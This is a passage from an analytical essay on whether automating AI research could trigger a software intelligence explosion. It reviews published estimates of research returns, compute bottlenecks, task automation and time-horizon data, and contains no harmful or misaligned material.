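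Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort per unit. By that definition, the same figures show that recalcitrance fell by a factor of more than 150,000, because a doubling in 2014 added about three million times as many units of chip capacity as a doubling in 1971. Thorstad's reply to Bostrom concludes that recalcitrance rose, which is true of the effort per doubling.

Thorstad could reply, with good reason, that intelligence doesn't rise in proportion to chip capacity. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and he doubts anyone would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent. He cites evidence that exponential increases in compute have brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. If each doubling of chip capacity adds the same amount of intelligence, the effort needed for each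 of those gains did rise 18-fold.

This is a serious problem for Bostrom's and Chalmers's arguments, which are about rising intelligence. It matters less for the Jones equation, where *A* determines how many researchers the chips can run, and each researcher could be as intelligent as before. Ord points out that the equation therefore models a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. He suggests treating it as a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter.

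Thorstad's demand for evidence over many orders of magnitude still applies, because an r above 1 today could be below 1 after a thousandfold improvement. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1, because software will run into computational and physical limits, but they say nobody knows how far away those limits are. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over AI research. The low end is a millionfold gain, or about 20 doublings. In the example with r = 1.2, growth after 20 doublings would be only four times as fast as at the start, so progress could accelerate all the way to the limit without looking much like an explosion.

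### Estimates from before 2025

For years the best-known estimates of r came from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with the resulting progress in several industries and in the US economy as a whole. For the whole economy, they found that β was about 3.1 if λ was 1, which makes r about 0.32. If AI research had a similar r, automating it would not lead to acceleration.

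But this figure has weak support. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, reanalysed the data and got a similar r of about 0.25, but found that research effort and productivity had risen together so closely from 1948 to 2014 that it was hopeless to estimate λ and β separately. For that purpose, the 67 years of data gave about as much information as three independent observations. By the usual statistical standards, the three researchers couldn't even rule out that measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

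Erdil and colleagues then estimated r for five kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (the Stockfish program) | 0.83 | standard error of 0.15 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The chess estimate uses the best data. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on a shared computing platform. Erdil and colleagues used the number of tests per day as the input and the program's efficiency as the output, with 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024. Their estimate is below 1, but not by enough to rule out a true value above 1. It also measures the returns to running more tests, which aren't the same as the returns to adding researchers.

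This case also exposed a problem with the quickest way to estimate r, which is to divide the output's growth rate by the input's. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing grew by 23%, so the quick method gives 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate.

The other four estimates are much weaker. Each relies on a single figure for how fast the software improved, which is compared with the number of people who published papers in the field. For SAT solvers, even that figure is indirect. Erdil and colleagues derived it from a published finding that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

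The estimate of r also depends on whom we count. For a chess program, we could count only the people working on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing software. The narrower group often grows much faster when a field is new, so counting only that group gives a lower estimate of r.

Forecasts have nonetheless used these numbers. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default r of 1.25 for software and cites Erdil and colleagues for it.

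### Estimates for AI software

The 2025 estimates bear more directly on the question because they use data on AI itself. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared the speed of recent software progress with the growth in the number of human AI researchers. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1. If so, they argue, the first AI systems able to do all of AI research could create far more advanced ones within months, even with fixed compute.

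*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a roughly even chance that this kind of feedback loop would make progress accelerate, and Forethought's model uses 60%.

By late 2026, two newer figures had replaced the older ones from chess and the wider economy. The first comes from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r in three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate's data and assumptions are "shakier than most people realize".

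Cunningham and colleagues produced the other, lower estimate in September 2026. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort, counting both staff and compute, each triple every year. Dividing the two growth rates gives an r of exactly 1, which is the threshold.

That result depends heavily on which measure of software progress they use. They list several others, and each implies a different r if research effort still triples every year:

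| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What it covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining (the basic stage of training), small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining, largest models | 0.83 |
| 3 times | Pretraining, the figure they use | 1.00 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 1.14 |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 2.10 |

The calculation also uses the quick method that went wrong for Stockfish. This method is exact only when efficiency grows at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues think that reasonably describes the past, but they don't expect it to hold if AI starts to speed up research. They also had no data on how AI companies divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

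The two results aren't directly comparable either, because Cunningham and colleagues count chips as part of research effort, while Ho and Whitfill count researchers. In a software intelligence explosion, the stock of chips is fixed, so the relevant r is the return to adding researchers alone. Chan and colleagues note that this is lower than the return to increasing all inputs together. An r of 1 for all inputs would therefore mean an r below 1 for researchers alone.

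The estimates are compatible with either acceleration or no acceleration. Those made specifically for AI software point towards acceleration, but the effect is small compared with how much the estimates change when researchers measure progress or effort differently.

### How fast, if r is above 1

Chan and colleagues work out what Ho and Whitfill's numbers would mean if they held after full automation. On average, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency would then multiply the growth rate by 2^0.39 = 1.31, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today's after about 17 months.

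On the same assumptions, the model reaches infinity only about two months later. Chan and colleagues don't expect that to happen, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They also note that economists have tested equations like this one on growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than the growth in this scenario.

The timing also depends on a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. This value is strange because Jones included λ to capture duplicated work, which should make it 1 or less. A review that Erdil and colleagues cite also found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort.

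If we keep r the same but set λ to 0.6, β becomes 0.43. The growth rate then rises by only 12% with each doubling, and progress takes about three years, instead of a year and a half, to become ten times as fast. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference λ − β determines how quickly. The speed is harder to forecast than whether progress accelerates at all, because when inputs and outputs grow together, the data can give a reasonable estimate of the ratio while leaving both exponents almost unknown.

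Other errors could bias estimates of r in either direction. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better ways for models to use tools, and including those would raise r. But AI companies made their past software gains while their stock of chips was growing fast, and some of the gains depended on that growth. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large improvements at high levels of training compute but relatively small ones at low levels. An estimate that credits all of these gains to researchers will be too high if the stock of chips stops growing. Researchers also need chips to run experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got conflicting results from two models of how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips.

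## Can AI research keep accelerating if compute stays fixed?

To find out whether an idea for training better models works, researchers usually have to train one model with it and one without it and compare them, which takes chips. The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that if a company gains a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of those researchers may end up waiting to run experiments.

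With fixed compute, an AI company could make its experiments less wasteful, but only up to a point. After that, progress would slow as ideas got harder to find, no matter how many researchers it had.

The same chips also have to run the AI researchers. Some models, such as the one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), cover this inference compute but not experimental compute, so they can't settle whether the objection is right. That depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

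### How much is extra thinking worth?

Economists often describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function. If experiments and thinking have equal weight, it is

F = [½E^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *E* is experimental compute, *L* is cognitive labour and *F* is research output. "Constant elasticity" means that σ stays the same whatever the ratio of *L* to *E*. Suppose *E* and *L* both start at 1, so *F* is also 1, and then automation multiplies *L* by 1,000 while *E* stays the same.

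If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and *F* = 1 / (½ + ½ × 1/1,000) = 1.998, so a thousand times as much thinking only roughly doubles research output. Unlimited thinking would remove the second term in the denominator, so *F* can never go above 2.

If σ is 2, ρ is ½, and F = (½ + ½ × √1,000)² = 266. In this case there is no ceiling.

| σ | Research output with 1,000 times the labour | With a million times the labour | Ceiling |
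|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 266 | 250,500 | none |

Whitfill and Wu combine this function with the Jones equation by putting *F* where the number of researchers used to be:

Ȧ/A = δ F^λ A^(−β)

If σ is below 1, *F* stops rising once near its ceiling. From then on, the growing AI workforce achieves no more than a human team of fixed size would, and progress slows whenever β is above zero. Lasting acceleration would require ideas to get easier to find, in which case human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

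If σ is above 1, the threshold is the same as before, r > 1. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, *F* grows only with the square root of the workforce, so the threshold rises to r > 2. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for AI research, 1.2 to 1.9, would all be below 2 if they measure the return to research effort as a whole.

### Estimating σ from wages and chip prices

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. Their data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek.

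The method assumes that companies do their research as cheaply as they can. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a company should use more compute per researcher, and σ measures how much more:

ln(E/L) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

For example, if relative wages rise by 10% and the company responds by using 20% more compute per researcher, σ is about 2. If it uses only 5% more, σ is about 0.5.

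The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between thinking and compute is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies they are strong substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research spending rose. If the two were complements, that share should have fallen, because companies would have needed to spend relatively more on researchers to use the cheap compute.

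But frontier models also grew much larger over this period, and an experiment large enough to guide the design of a 2016 model might be useless for a 2024 model. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version that replaces experimental compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its latest training run. They estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ can't be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without more frontier experiments.

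An invented example shows how one set of purchases can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, the price of compute halves and frontier training runs become four times as large. A frontier experiment now costs twice as much. A company that used to split its research budget evenly between staff and compute now spends 60% on compute.

- Measured in raw compute, the company buys three times as much per researcher after the price halves, so σ is about 1.6.
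- Measured in frontier experiments, it buys 25% fewer per researcher after the price doubles, so σ is about 0.4.

Both versions have problems. Adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. The frontier version depends on a very rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experimental compute, so they assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024.

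This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant and cancels experimental compute out of the second regression, so the estimate of σ comes entirely from changes in headcount. The headcount figures include operations and product staff as well as researchers.

Both results hold up when Whitfill and Wu leave out 2024 or include only DeepMind. But when they calculate compute prices differently, the baseline σ falls from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results of all these checks qualitatively similar, yet a σ of 0.89 would put a ceiling on research, while 2.58 would not. The lower estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so it is also consistent with a σ of 1. The analysis uses fewer than 30 observations, and Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

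### What companies spend on experiments

Later figures cast doubt on the one-third ratio. Epoch AI used press reports of documents shown to investors to estimate that, in 2024, OpenAI spent $3 billion on what OpenAI called training compute and $2 billion on research compute. Final training runs took only about a tenth of the combined $5 billion, so most of the "training" budget must have paid for something else.

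Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their spending when they listed on the stock exchange.

| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

These companies spent three to nine dollars on other research and development compute for every dollar they spent on final runs. Not all of that went to experiments, and the companies don't publish a further breakdown.

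This suggests that experiments are valuable, since companies wouldn't pay so much for them if a few more researchers could do the same job. But we can't infer σ from this. A company could spend 90% of its budget on compute today and still be able to replace much of that compute if thinking became a thousand times cheaper.

Companies that follow the leaders offer a possible test of whether knowledge can replace experiments, because they can learn from others which ideas work. If it can, followers should spend a larger share of their compute on final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax's share is larger than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu don't draw a conclusion from three companies.

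### Ways around a shortage of experiments

Tom Davidson replied to the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a few months before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates. At the time, the numerical case for the objection relied on estimates from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited a σ of 0.7 for US manufacturing, which would limit AI research to five or six times its current speed even with unlimited AI researchers.

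Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research. Most of them measure short-run effects, and longer-run studies find higher values, perhaps because businesses reorganise around whatever has become plentiful. The studies also tend to cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, while an intelligence explosion could change it by a factor of thousands or millions. AI researchers can also run experiments at a thousandth of the normal scale, which a washing-machine factory can't do with its products.

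These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figures, but they don't show that σ is higher in AI research. Davidson suggests that AI workers could reorganise research in days or weeks, so the long-run value of σ would apply almost at once, but he has no data on this. He also mentions that AI systems could in principle simulate experiments instead of running them, but admits that this isn't practical. The simulations would also need chips, probably far more than the experiments themselves.

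Another reply is that better researchers could have better ideas, design more informative experiments and stop unpromising runs early. Davidson therefore finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, and a speedup of at least tenfold implies a σ of at least 0.77. His best guess for σ is between 0.83 and 1.

The support for this is mostly expert opinion. Davidson talked to AI researchers, and he cites a survey in which eight researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they account for differences in researcher quality, which Whitfill and Wu leave out of their model.

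Davidson also argues that experiments need less compute as software improves. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. In the production function above, doubling both inputs doubles output for any σ, so the threshold for acceleration goes back to r > 1 and the ceiling disappears.

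The factual part of this reply is well supported. As Eth and Davidson note, better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient. The disputed part is whether experiments on models of a fixed ability remain useful as the best models improve. If experiments need models close to the frontier, better software doesn't help, because it improves the frontier models as much as the experimental ones.

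Davidson answers that the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of chips. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is a strong argument against a σ near zero, though he gives no figures. It also depends on the progress having come from research, when some of it may have come from larger training runs.

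### Do small experiments predict large runs?

A company can also save compute by testing ideas on small models and extrapolating. Davidson lists this as one of several routes to better AI, any one of which might be enough. There is now more direct evidence on this route than on the others.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much past inventions help at different scales. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, using models with at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the amount of compute used in 2023, they estimate that even an early transformer would have had a 352-fold advantage.

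In total, they account for a 3,360-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. The switch to transformers and a better rule for balancing model size against training data, both of which help more at larger scales, together produced a gain of about 1,300-fold. All the other changes they counted multiplied that by only about 2.6.

An important invention can look modest in a small experiment, and some inventions might even make small models worse, which is a problem for researchers with a fixed stock of chips. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute. Once a company reaches that limit, it needs more chips before any new discovery can raise capability further.

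But Gundlach and colleagues used only small models to find that the transformer's advantage grows with model size. They knew what to look for, and the inventors of a new design wouldn't, but their result suggests that researchers can spot such inventions by testing them at several small sizes and looking at the trend. Cunningham and colleagues add that companies may have found inventions that work best at large scale because they expected to keep getting more chips. If the supply stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for ideas that don't need more chips.

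*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Researchers had found that trends in models below about 100 million parameters were unreliable. The paper traces much of the problem to poorly chosen training settings, such as how fast a model learns. Small models are very sensitive to these settings. The team found no usable trend when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings for each model size, but with 256 combinations, the trend across models of 4 to 34 million parameters predicted the results of one with 268 million.

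Tuning this thoroughly is feasible because small runs use so little compute. One run of a billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 65,536 runs of a 4-million-parameter model. Lourie and colleagues also used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs to recover the answer to a transformer design question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle.

Their method's predictions became unreliable when extrapolated much further than about tenfold in model size. In the transformer example, one way of extending the trends predicted that the worse design would eventually win, and the team had to judge which comparison to trust. The method also doesn't work for research on training data, because models trained on different data can have the same score in training but different abilities.

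*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes a team that extrapolated further, accurately predicting the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs with a thousandth of the compute. It also cites work in which small models stopped being a good guide to choosing data once other training settings changed. Small experiments alone can't show whether their results will hold at a larger scale, so researchers still have to run larger ones.

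Extrapolating from small runs also doesn't remove the ceiling. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, learning from runs a thousandth of the size gives a company a thousand times as many useful experiments. This raises the ceiling a thousandfold, but only once, and companies already use small runs. With σ below 1, research output can keep rising only if AI systems learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller fractions of a frontier run. None of these studies tested whether AI systems can do that.

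Davidson's overall estimate is a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. He expects any shortage of experiments to matter mainly in the later stages, because values of σ between 0.83 and 1 give similar results at first. But the results diverge fairly early. With 1,000 times the labour, research output is already three times as high at a σ of 1 as at 0.83.

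Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies measure σ directly by giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing what they achieve. As a cheaper option, companies could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The answers would have to be very precise. With equal weights on labour and compute, doubling the researchers alone raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2. A small error in a manager's guess could therefore make it impossible to tell whether adding researchers can at most double output or can raise it without limit.

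## Must AI do every research task?

The Jones equation measures research labour with a single number, so it implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research group, points out the awkward implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The equation also implies that enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a good one, even if there are parts of the job that no copy can do.

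*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) divides research into many tasks. People can do all of them, but machines can do only some. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, so the tasks machines can't do limit research as a whole. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that sectors where productivity rises slowly tend to take up a growing share of the economy.

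Suppose research consists of ten equally important tasks, and a lab has 100 researchers, ten on each task. Let σ be 0.5, which makes research output the harmonic mean of the ten task outputs, an average that low values pull down sharply. Each task starts with an output of 10, so research output is also 10. Then AI takes over five tasks and does them infinitely well.

- The harmonic mean of five tens and five infinities is 20, so output doubles.
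- The lab moves the 50 researchers it has freed to the five remaining tasks. Each task now has 20 people, and output doubles again to 40.

Perfect AI on half the tasks therefore makes research four times as productive. After that, more AI labour on the same five tasks adds nothing.

Aghion and colleagues find that if AI takes over some tasks and then automation stops, research gets a one-time boost, but its long-run growth rate usually stays the same. If AI instead takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. The number of researchers per task then grows exponentially, and so can technology, but its growth rate doesn't keep rising. They find that when σ is below 1, growth explodes only if machines can do every task.

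Benjamin Jones, one of the three, later calculated the limits in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), assuming that σ is 0.5 and that a third of research spending goes to machines and other non-labour inputs. Making all those inputs infinitely productive at what they already do would speed up research by a factor of only 2.25. If they also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do now, the limit would rise to 4, and if they took over 90%, it would rise to 225. He concludes that the share of tasks AI can do matters much more than how well it does them.

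His main evidence for a σ of 0.5 comes from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which found about that value in the median field. But that study looked at how people combine in teams, and AI and people may combine differently. He also points out that in his own work, his computer takes a minute to do a matrix calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

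### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli applies the task model to AI research and separates two ways that AI can improve.

**Capability**, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. **Efficiency**, ν, is how much output AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute. If an AI gets better at writing code it could already write, that counts as a gain in efficiency, even though most people would call it a gain in capability. Efficiency times the stock of inference compute gives the total supply of AI labour, *X*, measured in human researchers.

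With *L* human researchers and unlimited AI labour, the most research that a lab can do is

ceiling = L(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

This generalises the ten-task example, where α and σ were both 0.5, so the ceiling was 0.5^(−2) = 4 times the human-only level. Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, which makes the exponent −2.56. Research can then reach at most 2^2.56 ≈ 5.9 times the human-only level with half of tasks automated, and about 366 times with 90% automated.

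Research can also never exceed *L* + *X*, the total supply of human and AI labour, however many tasks AI can do. The table uses his formula, with σ at 0.61, to show how the two limits interact. Each entry is research output as a multiple of what the human staff would achieve alone.

| AI labour compared with human staff | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
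| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

Moving down a column shows the effect of improving efficiency alone. In the first column, going from 100 to 1,000 times the human staff raises research output by only 6%, because people still have to do half the tasks.

Improving capability alone means moving along a row. With AI labour at ten times the human staff, raising automation from 90% to 99% achieves nothing, because the amount of AI labour stays the same. The AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of it, so each task gets less compute.

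Neither kind of progress can therefore replace the other for long.

### Acceleration without full automation

In this model, some tasks always remain human. Acceleration is still possible, because the ceiling can keep rising. Tadepalli assumes that

1 − α = A^(−μ) and ν = c A^η

where *A* is the general level of AI technology, *c* is a constant, and μ and η say how strongly capability and efficiency respond to it. Each doubling of *A* removes the same fraction of whatever human-only work is left. The human share never reaches zero, but the ceiling has no upper limit. It is 366 times the human-only level at 90% automation, 134,000 times at 99% and 49 million times at 99.9%.

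This differs from the shortage of experiments in Whitfill and Wu's model, where the importance of the scarce input and the ceiling were both fixed. It also differs from the steady automation that Aghion and colleagues considered, in which AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. In Tadepalli's model, AI takes over a constant fraction per doubling of technology, so automation speeds up when progress does.

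Progress keeps accelerating only if the ceiling and the supply of AI labour both rise fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With λ for duplicated effort and β for ideas getting harder to find, as in the Jones equation, the two conditions are

efficiency returns = λη/β > 1

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

The first condition is the familiar one that r is above 1, applied to the efficiency of running AI researchers, and the second is new. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress speeds up or slows down.

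The earlier example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, shows what the second condition adds. If η is 1, efficiency returns are 1.2, which would be enough for acceleration if AI did all the research. With σ at 0.61, capability returns are above 1 only if μ is above 0.325, so each doubling of technology has to automate at least a fifth of the remaining human work. Progress accelerates if each doubling automates 30%, but eventually slows if it automates only 15%, because people can't get through their share of the work fast enough.

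AI therefore doesn't have to do every research task, provided the human share keeps shrinking quickly. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a model with several research sectors, where bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. But the assumption that AI will keep removing the same fraction of the remaining work is strong. The last few tasks could be much harder to automate than earlier ones, and Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which tasks those will be.

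### Estimating capability from time horizons

AI companies don't publish a full list of their research tasks, so outsiders can't directly measure the share that is automated. Anthropic has sorted its model research and development into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has released only the overall shares.

Tadepalli instead uses data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. To work out how much more research AI can do as its horizon grows, he also needs to know how much research work consists of long tasks.

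He estimates this from 96 METR tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, weighting each task by its length. For tasks longer than four hours, he fits a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of length divides the share of work in longer tasks by the same factor. That factor is about 2.5, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work.

The calculation of capability returns then goes as follows:

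1. Since 2023, time horizons have doubled every 131 days, or about 2.79 times a year.
2. Some of that growth came from larger training runs, which a software intelligence explosion can't count on. Tadepalli attributes 46% of it to software, which leaves 1.28 doublings a year.
3. Each doubling shrinks the human-only share by a factor of 2.5, which is 1.31 halvings. Software alone therefore halves the human-only share about 1.67 times a year.
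4. Research staff at leading AI companies have doubled about 1.24 times a year.
5. Capability returns are 1.67 / ((1 − 0.61) × 1.24) ≈ 3.45.

This is far above the threshold of 1, but the 95% range runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The third step is the weakest. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, so the estimate provides little information about projects that last weeks or months. If the fit starts at one hour instead of four, each doubling of the horizon automates only 30% of the remaining work, and capability returns fall to about 1.4.

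Length may also be the wrong measure of difficulty. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, unlike much of research. Deciding whether to abandon a line of experiments might take an experienced researcher ten minutes, but an AI with a ten-hour horizon may still do it badly.

The human-only share of research can be estimated more directly from how much of the work AI already does. According to Chan and colleagues, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development in March 2026 with only high-level human oversight, and 26% by August. If the remaining 74% is the human-only share, it was halving about once a year, whereas the time-horizon method implies 3.7 halvings a year before training compute is taken out. With the slower rate, the calculation above gives capability returns of about 0.95, just below the threshold. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact number, because it comes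 from five months of data at one company, and what AI does at a company can lag well behind what it could do. But it is a reason to doubt that capability returns are as far above the threshold as the earlier estimate of 3.45.

### Efficiency is the closer call

To measure efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how much less compute AI needs each year to reach a fixed level of performance. Dividing each by the growth in research staff shows how much the estimates differ.

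| What the estimate measures | Efficiency gain per year | Weight | Implied efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, after removing hardware gains | 3.2 times | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train language models | 2.7 times | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train image classifiers | 2.5 times | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Language-model training, counting only inventions that help equally at every scale | 1.1 times | 1/6 | 0.10 |

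The weighted average of the efficiency returns is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. Only the first row measures the relevant quantity, the compute needed to run AI, and its data come from a small set of open models over about a year and a half. The other three rows are about training, and he uses them as a check.

The last row, from Gundlach and colleagues, changes the average a lot. Without it, the average would be about 1.26. But if experimental compute counts as a research input along with staff, inputs have grown faster and efficiency returns fall to 0.80. Either choice is defensible, and they put the answer on opposite sides of the threshold.

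Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges.

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

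The 49% is how often the conditions hold across input ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. He warns that it isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, and different ranges or weights would change it.

It also applies only if nothing outside the model prevents an explosion. The model omits training and experimental compute, which could run short, and adding either as an essential input would make an explosion harder. Including other omitted factors could make one easier. Tadepalli leaves out full automation. He also treats an AI with better research judgement than any human as merely a more efficient worker on tasks that involve judgement, so his model can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman judgement.

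### Picking the low apples

In the task model, more AI labour always helps at least a little until research reaches the ceiling. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) consider a different limit, that AI may run out of improvements it can find.

They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while AI agents are cheap and fast but can reach only the lower ones. If *h* is the share of apples within an agent's reach, then

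apples left = h × e^(−human effort − agent effort) + (1 − h) × e^(−human effort)

with each kind of effort scaled by how quickly it finds apples. Suppose *h* is 0.6. A huge amount of agent effort makes the first term almost zero, but the top 40% of the apples stay where they are until people pick them. A second team of identical agents would find nothing left to pick.

Cunningham and Shetty estimated that, as of March 2026, an agent could improve a well-studied algorithm by about as much as a professional could in a week to a month. But running the agent twice doesn't give twice as much progress. Each new generation of models produces a jump, and then progress returns to the human pace until the next, more capable generation. The jumps may blur into a smooth curve because companies release new models so often.

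One example is a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 77 records, the time fell from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, a new training method called Muon, cut the time by 21%, and large AI companies have since adopted it. Two of the AI contributions used standard programming tricks and cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. In another project, an agent tried about 700 changes to a small model's training over two days and found about 20 that helped, for a total improvement of 11%. Andrej Karpathy, who ran the project, said the gains were real but not yet groundbreaking research.

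The comparison isn't entirely fair, because AI joined the competition after people had already made many of the large gains. The evidence is also from early 2026, and the limit on what agents can do should move with every new model. The result supports the idea that agents were limited at that time, but it doesn't show how quickly the limit is moving.

Agents can still set off a self-sustaining process if the apples make them taller. When agents improve AI, the next generation can reach higher, and the condition for this to continue without human help is

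new apples per unit of extra reach × extra reach per apple > 1

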